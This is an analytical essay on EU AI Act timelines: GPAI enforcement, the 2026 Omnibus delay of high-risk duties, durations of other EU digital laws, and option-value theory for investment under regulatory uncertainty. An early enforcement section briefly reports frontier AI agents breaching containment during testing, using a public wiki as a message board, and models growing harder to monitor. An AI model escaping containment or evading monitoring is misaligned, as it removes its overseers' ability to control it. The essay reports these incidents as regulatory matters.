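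Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A company could have predicted this, because the Commission had warned in its July 2025 guidelines that providers outside the Code might face more requests for information, since the Office would know less about how they comply. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In its requests, by contrast, the Office assumed that providers had already classified their models, prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Mätzler's firm represents GPAI providers before the Office, so he has seen the change first-hand, but he also has an interest in its clients taking it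 seriously.

The Commission's tone hardened in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

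OpenAI and Anthropic had by then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests and says that the panel contributed questions. The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. In November it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

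By early December the Commission had neither fined a frontier developer nor restricted a model under the Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying, more cautiously, that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

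Both incidents happened during testing, so it is unclear whether the Act covers them. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this excludes the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Both views have some support in the texts. Under the Act's preamble, providers are expected to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, which, according to the Commission's guidelines, begins when the main training run starts. The exemption is also harder to invoke if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. No court has ruled on the point, and the Code cannot settle it because a voluntary document cannot extend the scope of the law.

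Critics think the Commission has been too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints in October about the pace and resources of enforcement. In November, an open letter from three civil society organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to be ready to impose fines and even order removal from the market. It also asked for the capacity to check what developers declare about their models, since the strictest duties depend on those declarations. For a company trying to predict enforcement, the size of the AI Office may matter as much as its legal powers, because a small office has to choose its cases. So far it has gone first to companies that did not answer and then to those whose incidents made headlines.

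### What a developer could have known, and when

Until spring 2022, a frontier developer's lawyers could correctly have advised that the AI Act was mostly a problem for its customers. From then until late 2023, they could tell that some regime was coming and could lobby over its shape, but any compliance work risked being wasted. A team that planned around the Council's text would have written instructions excluding high-risk uses, which would have helped little with the duties that eventually applied.

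Developers knew the outline of the rules from December 2023 and the dates from July 2024, but much of the detail was still missing. For example, a developer could read about some kind of training-data summary 25 months before the duty to publish one applied, and could have started keeping records of its sources. But it saw the template, which set the level of detail it had to make public, only nine days before the duty applied.

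The final Code was published only three weeks before the safety duties applied, but the duties were less of a surprise than that timing suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and Mistral, promised to do the same. The Code's safety chapter drew heavily on this practice. Developers had also been reading and criticising drafts of the Code since November 2024, more than eight months before the duties applied. The final text mostly confirmed what companies with policy teams in Brussels expected, but smaller developers and those outside the drafting process had only those three weeks to prepare.

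The AI Act is a partial exception to the claim that slow lawmaking gives companies time to prepare. If Parliament and the Council had finished it in the average 17 months, they would have adopted it in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release and quite possibly without any duties on the models themselves. The longer negotiation gave legislators time to add those duties. Developers might have faced them later anyway, through an amendment or a separate law, but they could do little to prepare in the years before legislators added them.

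OpenAI and Anthropic could have known from July 2024 when enforcement would start and what the maximum fine would be, and neither changed. They could have guessed from the 2025 guidelines that the AI Office would begin by asking questions. Sixteen months after their duties began, they still don't know whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Commission, and perhaps the courts, will have to settle that.

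## The 2026 postponement: did the AI Act's dates hold?

The AI Act's dates held for GPAI models but not for high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were due to begin six days later. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act, which had been in force for less than two years.

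| Duty | First date | Current date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems released from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
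| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Makers of stand-alone systems now have 40 months from the Act's entry into force to prepare, more than even the Council asked for in 2022.

### Why the high-risk duties were not ready

The duties for high-risk systems are broad. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the system. Harmonised standards were supposed to show engineers how much is enough for each duty.

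In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, to write standards in ten areas by 30 April 2025. They had to start from a draft of the Act because the final text was not published until July 2024. Standards committees work by consensus, and the committee responsible was writing rules for hospitals, police forces and schools at the same time. By spring 2025 its chair expected the work to run into 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies cut a voting stage from their procedure so that they could finish by the end of 2026, still months after the standards were needed.

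Public authorities were late as well. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Euronews (2025) quotes Hanane Taidi, the head of an association of testing and certification companies, as saying that many governments had missed their August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the Act.

In the public debate, the postponement was mostly blamed on late standards. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks governments' delay in setting up national authorities mattered more. Standards are voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways, but the Act cannot work without national authorities. For some companies, the August deadline was nearly impossible to meet. For example, without a harmonised standard, the maker of a biometric identification system generally needs an outside body to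 assess it, and a national authority must approve that body before it can start work.

### From refusal to proposal

On 3 July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause on the high-risk duties and also on the GPAI duties, which were due to begin within a month. The next day Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period, because the deadlines were set in law.

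Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had been less categorical in June, when she said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready in time. A company that had followed her statements as well as Regnier's would have prepared for a possible delay, not just for August 2026 as Regnier's alone suggested.

The Commission kept its promise not to delay the GPAI duties, and within days of the letter Mistral said it would sign the Code of Practice. But on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after refusing to delay the high-risk duties, the Commission proposed to delay them. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cited missing standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. It estimated that the amendments as a whole would save businesses and administrations roughly €300 million to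 €430 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real policy options to compare.

Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) also points to sustained industry pressure. Both explanations are plausible, but the choice of which duties to delay favours the Commission's. The chief executives had asked for a pause on everything, but the main delay applied to the duties that lacked standards and supervisors. This is not conclusive, because the GPAI duties already applied by November, and suspending them would have been more awkward than postponing duties that had not started.

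### A trigger or a fixed date

The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to its own decision confirming that companies had adequate support in the form of harmonised standards, guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can write itself. The duties would have begun six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after for systems built into products. If the Commission made no decision, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

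If the Commission had made its decision on the day the amendment entered into force, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 27 January 2027. A company could therefore have narrowed the start date to a window of about ten months, and might have had only six months' notice of the exact day.

The EU's drafting manual advises against clauses of this kind, and several governments disliked this one. A Council working document of March 2026 collects comments from 21 governments on a draft that had already replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Germany wrote that the Commission's plan risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". If the plan survived, Germany wanted clear criteria for what counted as adequate support and a stronger say for member states in judging it. It preferred a fixed delay of twelve months for both groups of systems. Estonia, Ireland and Denmark also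 wanted fixed dates.

Austria wanted to keep the August 2026 date and postpone only the penalties, so that authorities could advise companies in the meantime. The GPAI duties worked similarly in their first year.

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March. Both deleted the trigger and kept the Commission's latest possible dates. Parliament's committees wanted fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

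Of the two designs, the trigger would have made it easier to predict what the rules required, because companies would have had standards or guidelines for at least six months before they had to comply, unless the backstop date came first. The timing would have been harder to predict, and every affected industry would have had a reason to lobby the Commission over when to make its decision.

The date is fixed, so a company can write 2 December 2027 into a budget or a contract today. But the standards may not be ready by then, and if they are late again, only another amendment can move the date.

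The fixed date is probably better for most companies. A firm that needs a year to rebuild a product could not have waited for a decision that gave it six months, so it would have had to start before it knew the deadline. The fixed date is also more lenient, because it gives everyone the longest delay the Commission had been willing to allow. A company could therefore have supported it for the certainty or just for the extra time.

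Denmark noticed that the Council's draft would also have postponed the Commission's deadline for publishing guidelines on what counts as high-risk. It wanted companies to have the guidelines at least six months before their duties began. The final law exempts the guidelines from the postponement, so the Commission's deadline of February 2026, which it missed, still stands.

### A company's choice in spring 2026

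The legal deadline remained 2 August 2026 until the Omnibus entered into force, even though politicians had promised to move it. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* warned that if the amendment came too late, the original duties would apply as written, probably before the standards were ready. In February, Finland had objected to adding new bans to the amendment because it feared that extra topics would slow the talks, and said companies needed to know the outcome well before August.

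By late March a delay looked likely, since Parliament and the Council agreed on the dates. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but reached one on 7 May, 87 days before the deadline. The talks took nine hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Official Journal published the law nine days before the deadline. The procedure took about eight months, less than half the average for files that end at first reading.

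A hypothetical company had to decide in April what to do about a redesigned tool for ranking job applicants, which it planned to release in September. It could keep selling the old version under the exemption for existing systems, but the new version had to meet whatever rules applied in September.

Suppose the compliance work takes four months and costs €400,000. If the company does it before the standards are out, it will have to redo part of it later for another €150,000. If the company waits and the August date stands, it will lose €1.2 million in sales, on top of the €400,000, while it holds the release back to do the work.

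| | Legislators postpone the duties | The August date stands |
|---|---|---|
| Company prepares in April | €550,000 | €550,000 |
| Company waits | €400,000 | €1,750,000 |

With these figures, waiting is cheaper only if the company thinks a postponement is at least 89% likely. A second company that would lose only €100,000 from a late release should wait if it puts the chance above 40%. If both had put the chance at 80%, the first should have prepared and the second should have waited. The postponement would then have left the first company €150,000 worse off than if it had waited, even though preparing was sensible.

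A company could have started on tasks that no standard was likely to change, such as recording where its training data came from, and put off the detailed testing. That would have reduced the harm from being wrong, but the company would still have had to guess which tasks were safe to start.

### What stayed and what legislators added

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the existing bans or the GPAI duties, and that most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. Frontier developers, as model providers, gained almost nothing from the delay. The main exception was the duty to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable way, which covers chatbots and image generators. The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market. Belgium and Greece opposed this in the Council, arguing that the public needed prompt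 protection from deepfakes and undisclosed AI content. Parliament wanted only three months, and legislators settled on four.

The Omnibus also gave frontier developers new duties and changed who supervises them. The details are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the law itself:

- From 2 December 2026 the Act bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, as well as those that produce intimate images without consent. Either ban can apply to a general-purpose image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.
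- The AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems that run on a GPAI model from the same company or group, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms and search engines.
- When the Office supervises such systems, it can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain the new bans. The ban on intimate images appeared in the position that Parliament's committees adopted on 18 March 2026, which gave developers eight and a half months' notice, compared with 19 months for the systemic-risk duties. But the change of supervisor probably makes enforcement easier to predict, since a developer can now deal with one office in Brussels about its chatbot instead of up to 27 national authorities.

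### A repair or a precedent

The institutions mainly argue that the old date had become unworkable. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators wrote that delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities would have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the date. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the purpose was legal certainty and that Parliament had extended some timelines while preserving the Act's structure, as the European Parliament reported after the June vote.

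This argument is strong, because keeping the August date would not have made the law predictable. Authorities, where they existed, would have had to either punish companies for missing requirements that nobody had yet explained or ignore the law for a year or more, and companies would have had to guess which.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo accepts the motive for the delay but doubts that it solves much, because she thinks the Act's real problems lie in its design. CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards in September 2026, and she thinks a standard that suits one sector may be nearly meaningless in another. Companies that make regulated products may face several overlapping assessments, and few outside bodies are qualified to do them all. In her view, the Omnibus gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain", which favours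 companies that can afford lawyers.

The new timetable partly supports her. Legislators urged the Commission to have its guidance ready "in due time". But they gave it until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems. Guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws are due a month earlier, which gives makers of regulated products a year to use them.

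Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that rewriting core provisions a few months before they apply undermines legitimate expectations and trust in the law. She also criticises the fast procedure and the lack of an impact assessment. Her argument about trust is much more persuasive than her claim about legitimate expectations, which would be hard to win in court after the *Plantanol* ruling on biofuels, because any company could read the proposal eight months before it became law.

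Companies that prepared early have the clearest complaint about the postponement, because they paid for work that their competitors could put off for 16 months. Some will also have to redo part of that work once the standards are published. The exemption for existing systems adds to their disadvantage, since a competitor that releases a high-risk system as late as November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements. The early work is still useful, because the duties are mostly the same and business customers may ask for the documentation anyway. But a compliance manager who argued for starting in 2025 will find it harder to get a budget next time.

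These events also encourage companies to treat EU deadlines as negotiable. Industry asked for a pause, and the Commission publicly refused, then proposed one within five months. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's other lead negotiator, told entrepreneurs and engineers that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", which sounds more like granting a request than making a technical repair.

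A delay was justified by the time the Commission proposed it, but the proposal came late. In spring 2025, the chair of the standards committee already expected the work to run into 2026. If the Commission had proposed fixed new dates that summer instead of ruling out a pause, legislators working at the same speed would have finished by about March 2026. Companies would have had the same extra time without spending spring 2026 guessing which deadlines would apply.

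Frontier developers have less reason to expect a delay. Mistral, which is one of them, signed the request for a pause, but the GPAI duties and the Commission's enforcement powers still began on time. The EU may tend to postpone a duty when the standards and authorities it depends on are missing, and the Code of Practice, though late, was ready before the GPAI duties applied.

Makers of high-risk AI systems may soon have another chance to ask for more time. The Commission plans to complete a "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws, in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. That would be at least eight months before the new date for stand-alone systems, and the Commission proposed the last delay about eight months before the original date.

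## How the timelines compare across EU digital laws

Of six large digital laws that the EU has passed since 2016, the GDPR and the AI Act took longest to adopt. The other four are:

- the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes online platforms act on illegal content and assess the risks they create
- the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat users and competitors
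- the Data Act, which gives people access to data from their connected devices and makes it easier to change cloud provider
- the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and hardware.

The dates below come from EUR-Lex. A law counts as adopted on the day Parliament and the Council signed it.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Main application date | Months, proposal to adoption | Months, in force to application | Months, proposal to application | Slippage |
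|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 Jan 2012 | 27 Apr 2016 | 24 May 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 51 | 24 | 76 | None |
| DSA | 15 Dec 2020 | 19 Oct 2022 | 16 Nov 2022 | 17 Feb 2024 | 22 | 15 | 38 | None |
| DMA | 15 Dec 2020 | 14 Sep 2022 | 1 Nov 2022 | 2 May 2023 | 20 | 6 | 28 | None |
| Data Act | 23 Feb 2022 | 13 Dec 2023 | 11 Jan 2024 | 12 Sep 2025 | 21 | 20 | 42 | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 15 Sep 2022 | 23 Oct 2024 | 10 Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2027 | 25 | 36 | 62 | Date still ahead |
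| AI Act | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 37 | 24 | 63 | None for the general date, 12 to 16 months for high-risk duties |

The figures are in full months. The two stages add up to slightly less than the total because a few weeks pass between signature and entry into force.

The totals for the six laws, from first draft to application, are 28, 38, 42, 62, 63 and 76 months, with a median of 52. The median is 23.5 months for adoption alone and 22 months for the preparation period. A typical law in this group therefore applies a little over four years after companies first see a draft, and they have the final text for nearly half of that time.

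Two of the application dates are debatable. The DMA began to apply in May 2023, but the Commission first had to designate the "gatekeepers" it covers, and the first six had until 7 March 2024 to comply, 38 months after the proposal. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were postponed and apply 79 months after the proposal. With these two dates, the median stays at 52 months and the range becomes 38 to 79 months.

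A law can take years to apply even when negotiations aren't slow. The Cyber Resilience Act took 62 months from proposal to full application, almost as long as the AI Act, but legislators adopted it in 25 months and then gave manufacturers three years to prepare. Preparation time is much more useful to a company than three more years of negotiation, because its engineers can work from a final text.

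Six laws are too few to say how often EU dates slip. Five have reached their main application date, and legislators postponed major duties in one of them. Even if these five were a random sample of EU digital laws, one in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. They are not a random sample, since all are large and well known, and the same Commission proposed every one except the GDPR within 21 months, including the DSA and the DMA on the same day. The table may therefore describe one unusually busy period better than it describes EU lawmaking in general.

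### Proposals that never became law

A table of finished laws also leaves out every proposal that failed. Two of them matter to technology companies.

The Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation on 10 January 2017 to replace an older directive on cookies and the confidentiality of communications. It wanted the regulation to apply from 25 May 2018, the same day as the GDPR. The Council did not agree its own position until February 2021, and talks with Parliament then stalled. In February 2025, 97 months after the proposal, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft.

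The Commission announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive on the same day, 28 months after proposing it in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue over damage caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In both cases, the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement.

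Leaving out the two withdrawn proposals makes the EU look faster and more predictable than it is, because a company reading a new proposal doesn't know whether it will become law. If the two count as laws whose application date never comes, the list becomes 28, 38, 42, 62, 63, 76, never, never. The median rises from 52 months to 62.5, and the range no longer has an upper end. Slippage also looks worse. A firm that planned around the ePrivacy draft would have prepared for rules in 2018 that never applied, which is a bigger error than any delay in the table.

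The two failures among these eight proposals were included for their relevance to technology companies, so two in eight is not a reliable failure rate. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026), a study of how long EU laws take, covers many more proposals. Between July 1999 and August 2024, legislators adopted 2,201 proposals under the ordinary procedure, while 260 were withdrawn or rejected, so about one in ten of the settled proposals failed.

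Lawmakers may still pursue the aims of a withdrawn proposal through another law. Some members of Parliament, for example, now want to add liability rules to the AI Act itself, as Uuk reported in October 2026. The Commission also plans to drop other proposals that lack support, including an energy tax reform stalled since 2021, according to Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026).

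### What makes an EU law slow

All six laws took longer than Parliament's 2019–2024 average for the stage at which they concluded. Five concluded at first reading after 20 to 37 months, compared with an average of 17. The GDPR went to a second reading and took 51 months, compared with an average of 39.

Those averages are also biased. Six months before the term ended, they were 15 and 37 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024). Both had risen by two months by the end of the term, probably because slow files enter the average only when they finish.

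Bressanelli and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because they leave out codifications and other files that legislators can pass quickly. The adopted laws in their data took 639 days on average, or 21 months. Most of the big digital laws took about that long. The DMA took 638 days, and the DSA and the Data Act took only slightly longer. The GDPR and the AI Act both took more than three years, which puts them in the slowest tenth.

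To find out what slows a law down, Bressanelli and colleagues followed 2,139 adopted and pending files month by month. Their method, event history analysis, estimates how much each feature of a file raises or lowers its chance of adoption in any month while it is still open. In the version of their model with all the main controls, the effects on that chance were roughly:

- 78% higher if the Commission presented the law as a response to a crisis, such as the pandemic
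- 23% higher if national leaders had recently named the file in their summit conclusions
- 15% lower if the law expanded the EU's powers
- 22% lower for a directive than for a regulation or decision
- 36% lower if the file was a priority in the Commission's work programme.

Long, complex proposals and those with heavy press coverage also took longer. The Commission may give priority to controversial files that need help to advance, which could explain the odd last result in the list. The other figures shouldn't be read as pure cause and effect either.

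Pressure from national leaders was most effective soon after a law was proposed. The effect faded and was gone after about 30 months, so it did little to help the files that were delayed the longest.

The effect of political disagreement is less clear. Klüver and Sagarzazu's *Ideological congruency and decision-making speed* used the same kind of analysis and found that ideological distance between the EU institutions slows lawmaking. Bressanelli and colleagues found no significant effect, although their data on distance end in March 2017.

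A law on frontier AI would be technical, attract a lot of press and probably give the Commission new powers, all of which slow legislation down. It would pass slightly faster as a regulation, and an AI disaster could speed it up much more.

### Faster ways to change the rules

The EU can legislate quickly when it wants to. The Commission proposed a regulation creating a digital COVID certificate in March 2021, and it applied 106 days later, even though it also required working software in every member state. Most changes to a frontier developer's obligations don't need a new law.

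| Channel | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New law | The six laws above, proposal to application | 28 to 76 months |
| New law in an emergency | COVID certificate, proposal to application | 3.5 months |
| Amendment | AI Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 8 months |
| Delegated act | A change to the AI Act's 10^25 threshold | 3 to 6 months for Parliament and Council to object, after the Commission adopts it |
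| Designation | DSA duties for a very large search engine | 4 months from notification |
| Guidelines | GPAI guidelines of 2025, consultation to publication | 3 months |
| Regulator's order | Italy's order against ChatGPT | 1 day until OpenAI blocked Italian users |

Fast lawmaking can help or hurt companies. The AI Omnibus mostly gave them more time, but it also banned AI-made intimate images at short notice, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

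The DSA has been in force since 2022, but its strictest duties apply only to services that the Commission designates as very large. The Commission has now designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Uuk. OpenAI could read those duties years in advance and knew its own user numbers, but once designated, it had only four months to comply.

### When a new frontier AI law could bind

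In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used the phrase four days earlier in an essay urging developers to slow down. Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). She also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on model testing and early warning.

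Von der Leyen did not promise a law on frontier models. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the initiatives in the speech, has three items under AI: the talks with developers, the work with partners, and projects to promote AI in industry. In Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the EU still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

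No proposal had followed by early December. On 9 October Commissioner Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) mentions such agents among the threats facing Europe, but its plans for competitiveness contain no law on frontier models. They do include a "digital transformation package", but that label is too vague to show what the package would cover.

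The Commission has been more willing to legislate on consumer products. Von der Leyen announced an EU Kids Act that is expected to cover AI chatbots, and on 11 November the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative and addictive design (Pliauškaitė, *Notes from the IAPP Europe*). If the Digital Fairness Act takes as long as the six laws did, it would apply between March 2029 and March 2033.

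EU leaders will return to AI in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If the Commission proposed a frontier AI law soon afterwards, on 1 March 2027, past durations would give these dates:

| Pace | Date the law would apply |
|---|---|
| Fastest of the six laws, 28 months | July 2029 |
| Median, 52 months | July 2031 |
| Slowest, 76 months | July 2033 |
| AI Omnibus, 8 months | November 2027 |
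| COVID certificate, 3.5 months | June 2027 |

A new, stand-alone law would probably not bind developers before mid-2029. A short amendment to the AI Act could bind them sooner, perhaps in early 2028. Such an amendment would probably take longer than the Omnibus, because governments agree more easily to postpone duties than to add them. Only an emergency would make a date in 2027 likely.

Parliament will probably hold its last votes in April 2029, before the European elections due that June. Even if a new law took only 20 months, as the DMA did, the Commission would have to propose it by about August 2027 for this Parliament to finish it. The next Parliament could take over an unfinished proposal, but with new members and often new negotiators. Until at least 2028, a frontier developer's obligations in the EU are therefore more likely to change through the AI Office's decisions and guidance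 than through a new law.

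## Theory: how uncertain rules affect decisions that cannot be undone

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, showed that the investment rule taught to business students fails when a company cannot reverse an investment but can postpone it. The rule is to invest in a project if its expected returns, discounted to today's money, exceed its cost. It fails because a company that invests today gives up the chance to learn something later that would have changed its mind. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting. The opportunity to invest later is like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price.

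Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The company should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of learning the price first, and the company should build at once.

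Bernanke concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980; published in a journal in 1983) that a company should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Possible good news gives no reason to wait, because a company that has already invested will benefit from it anyway. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, calls this Bernanke's "Bad News Principle". It doesn't assume that companies dislike risk, so even a company that likes risk should sometimes wait.

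The standard textbook on the subject, *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), describes the benefit of waiting as better but never complete information. This fits EU lawmaking well, because publishing a law settles some questions and leaves others to guidelines, regulators and courts.

### A data centre and a pending rule

Suppose a developer is considering a data centre whose value depends on a rule that legislators have yet to settle. The project gains €3 billion if the rule is favourable and loses €2 billion if it is not. Both outcomes are equally likely, so building now is worth €0.5 billion on average. If the developer waits until the rule is settled, it can build only if the rule is favourable and avoid the loss.

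At a discount rate of 10%, waiting two years is worth half of €3 billion divided by 1.1 twice, or about €1.24 billion, so at this rate the developer should wait. But the rate assumes the project would be just as good in two years. In a race between developers it would be worth less, because rivals will have trained better models and signed up customers. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of the theory, notes that a company can treat expected competition as a higher constant cost of waiting. If delay costs 40% a year, the developer divides by 1.4 for each year instead of 1.1.

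| | Delay costs 10% a year | Delay costs 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | €0.50 billion | €0.50 billion |
| Wait two years for the rule | €1.24 billion | €0.77 billion |
| Wait five years for the rule | €0.93 billion | €0.28 billion |

At the higher cost, the developer waits if the rule is two years away but builds at once if it is five years away. Bernanke's comparison gives the same answer. Waiting is worth €1 billion because it avoids an even chance of losing €2 billion. Two years of delay cost less than that (€0.73 billion), while five years cost more (€1.22 billion).

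The longest wait worth accepting is about eleven and a half years at 10% and three years and three months at 40%. Of the six large digital laws compared earlier, only the GDPR took longer than the shorter limit to go from proposal to adoption, though the AI Act came close. A developer in a fast race would therefore have waited for every law but the GDPR if it expected adoption to settle its question.

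The developer might not have to wait for the final vote. With a decision two years away and delay costing 40% a year, building now becomes the better choice once the developer thinks the favourable rule is at least 58% likely. A Council position or a leaked compromise could raise its estimate that far, so an advantage of a slow procedure with published drafts is that it releases information along the way. If delay costs 10% a year, the developer would need to be 79% sure, so a company under less competitive pressure needs much better information before it commits.

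Economists disagree about how much competition reduces the value of waiting. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition "drastically erodes" this value, so companies invest as soon as they expect a project to roughly break even. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) found that some of the value can survive even when companies can pre-empt each other. Competition can also encourage waiting if the first company to move bears the burden of learning something that helps everyone. For example, Meta faced an eleven-month delay over AI training, and its rivals could also use the resulting answer on legitimate interests.

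### Distant, near and postponed rules

Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, modelled a company that knows when a tax will change but may not know the new rate. If the company knows the rate, it usually starts adjusting at once, but if it is uncertain, it always stops investing for some time before the change. When the date is far off, the uncertain company invests as normal at first and pauses only as the date approaches.

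In Stokey's numerical example, a company pays tax at 20% and learns that in six months the rate will rise to either 22% or 42%, with roughly even odds. It stops investing for the full six months, then starts a burst of projects once it knows the rate. The burst is larger if the rate is 22%. Such a pause mainly delays investment, but a developer that pauses for six months may lose customers to a competitor. Stokey's result holds only if nobody else can take the project in the meantime.

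Knowing a rule early also makes it cheaper to adapt. Suppose a developer rebuilds its system for collecting training data every two years. Recording the source of each document might cost €2 million if engineers add it to the next rebuild, and €10 million if they reconstruct the records afterwards. Developers had 25 months' notice of the AI Act's training-data summary, which was enough time for a rebuild, but only nine days after the template came out, which was not. A later start date also helps by itself when equipment wears out quickly. Chips bought today will have earned most of their income before a rule that is five years away applies to them.

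Postponement is harder to plan for. In the data centre example, with delay costing 40% a year, the developer builds immediately if it hears at the start that the rule will take five years, but waits if it hears two. Suppose it hears two, and at the end of those two years legislators postpone the decision by another three. Waiting three more years is now worth €0.55 billion for every €0.50 billion the developer could expect from building at once, so it keeps waiting. Its total wait is five years, which was worth only €0.28 billion at the outset, compared with €0.50 billion for building immediately. A near date that is later postponed can therefore delay investment more than a distant date announced at the start.

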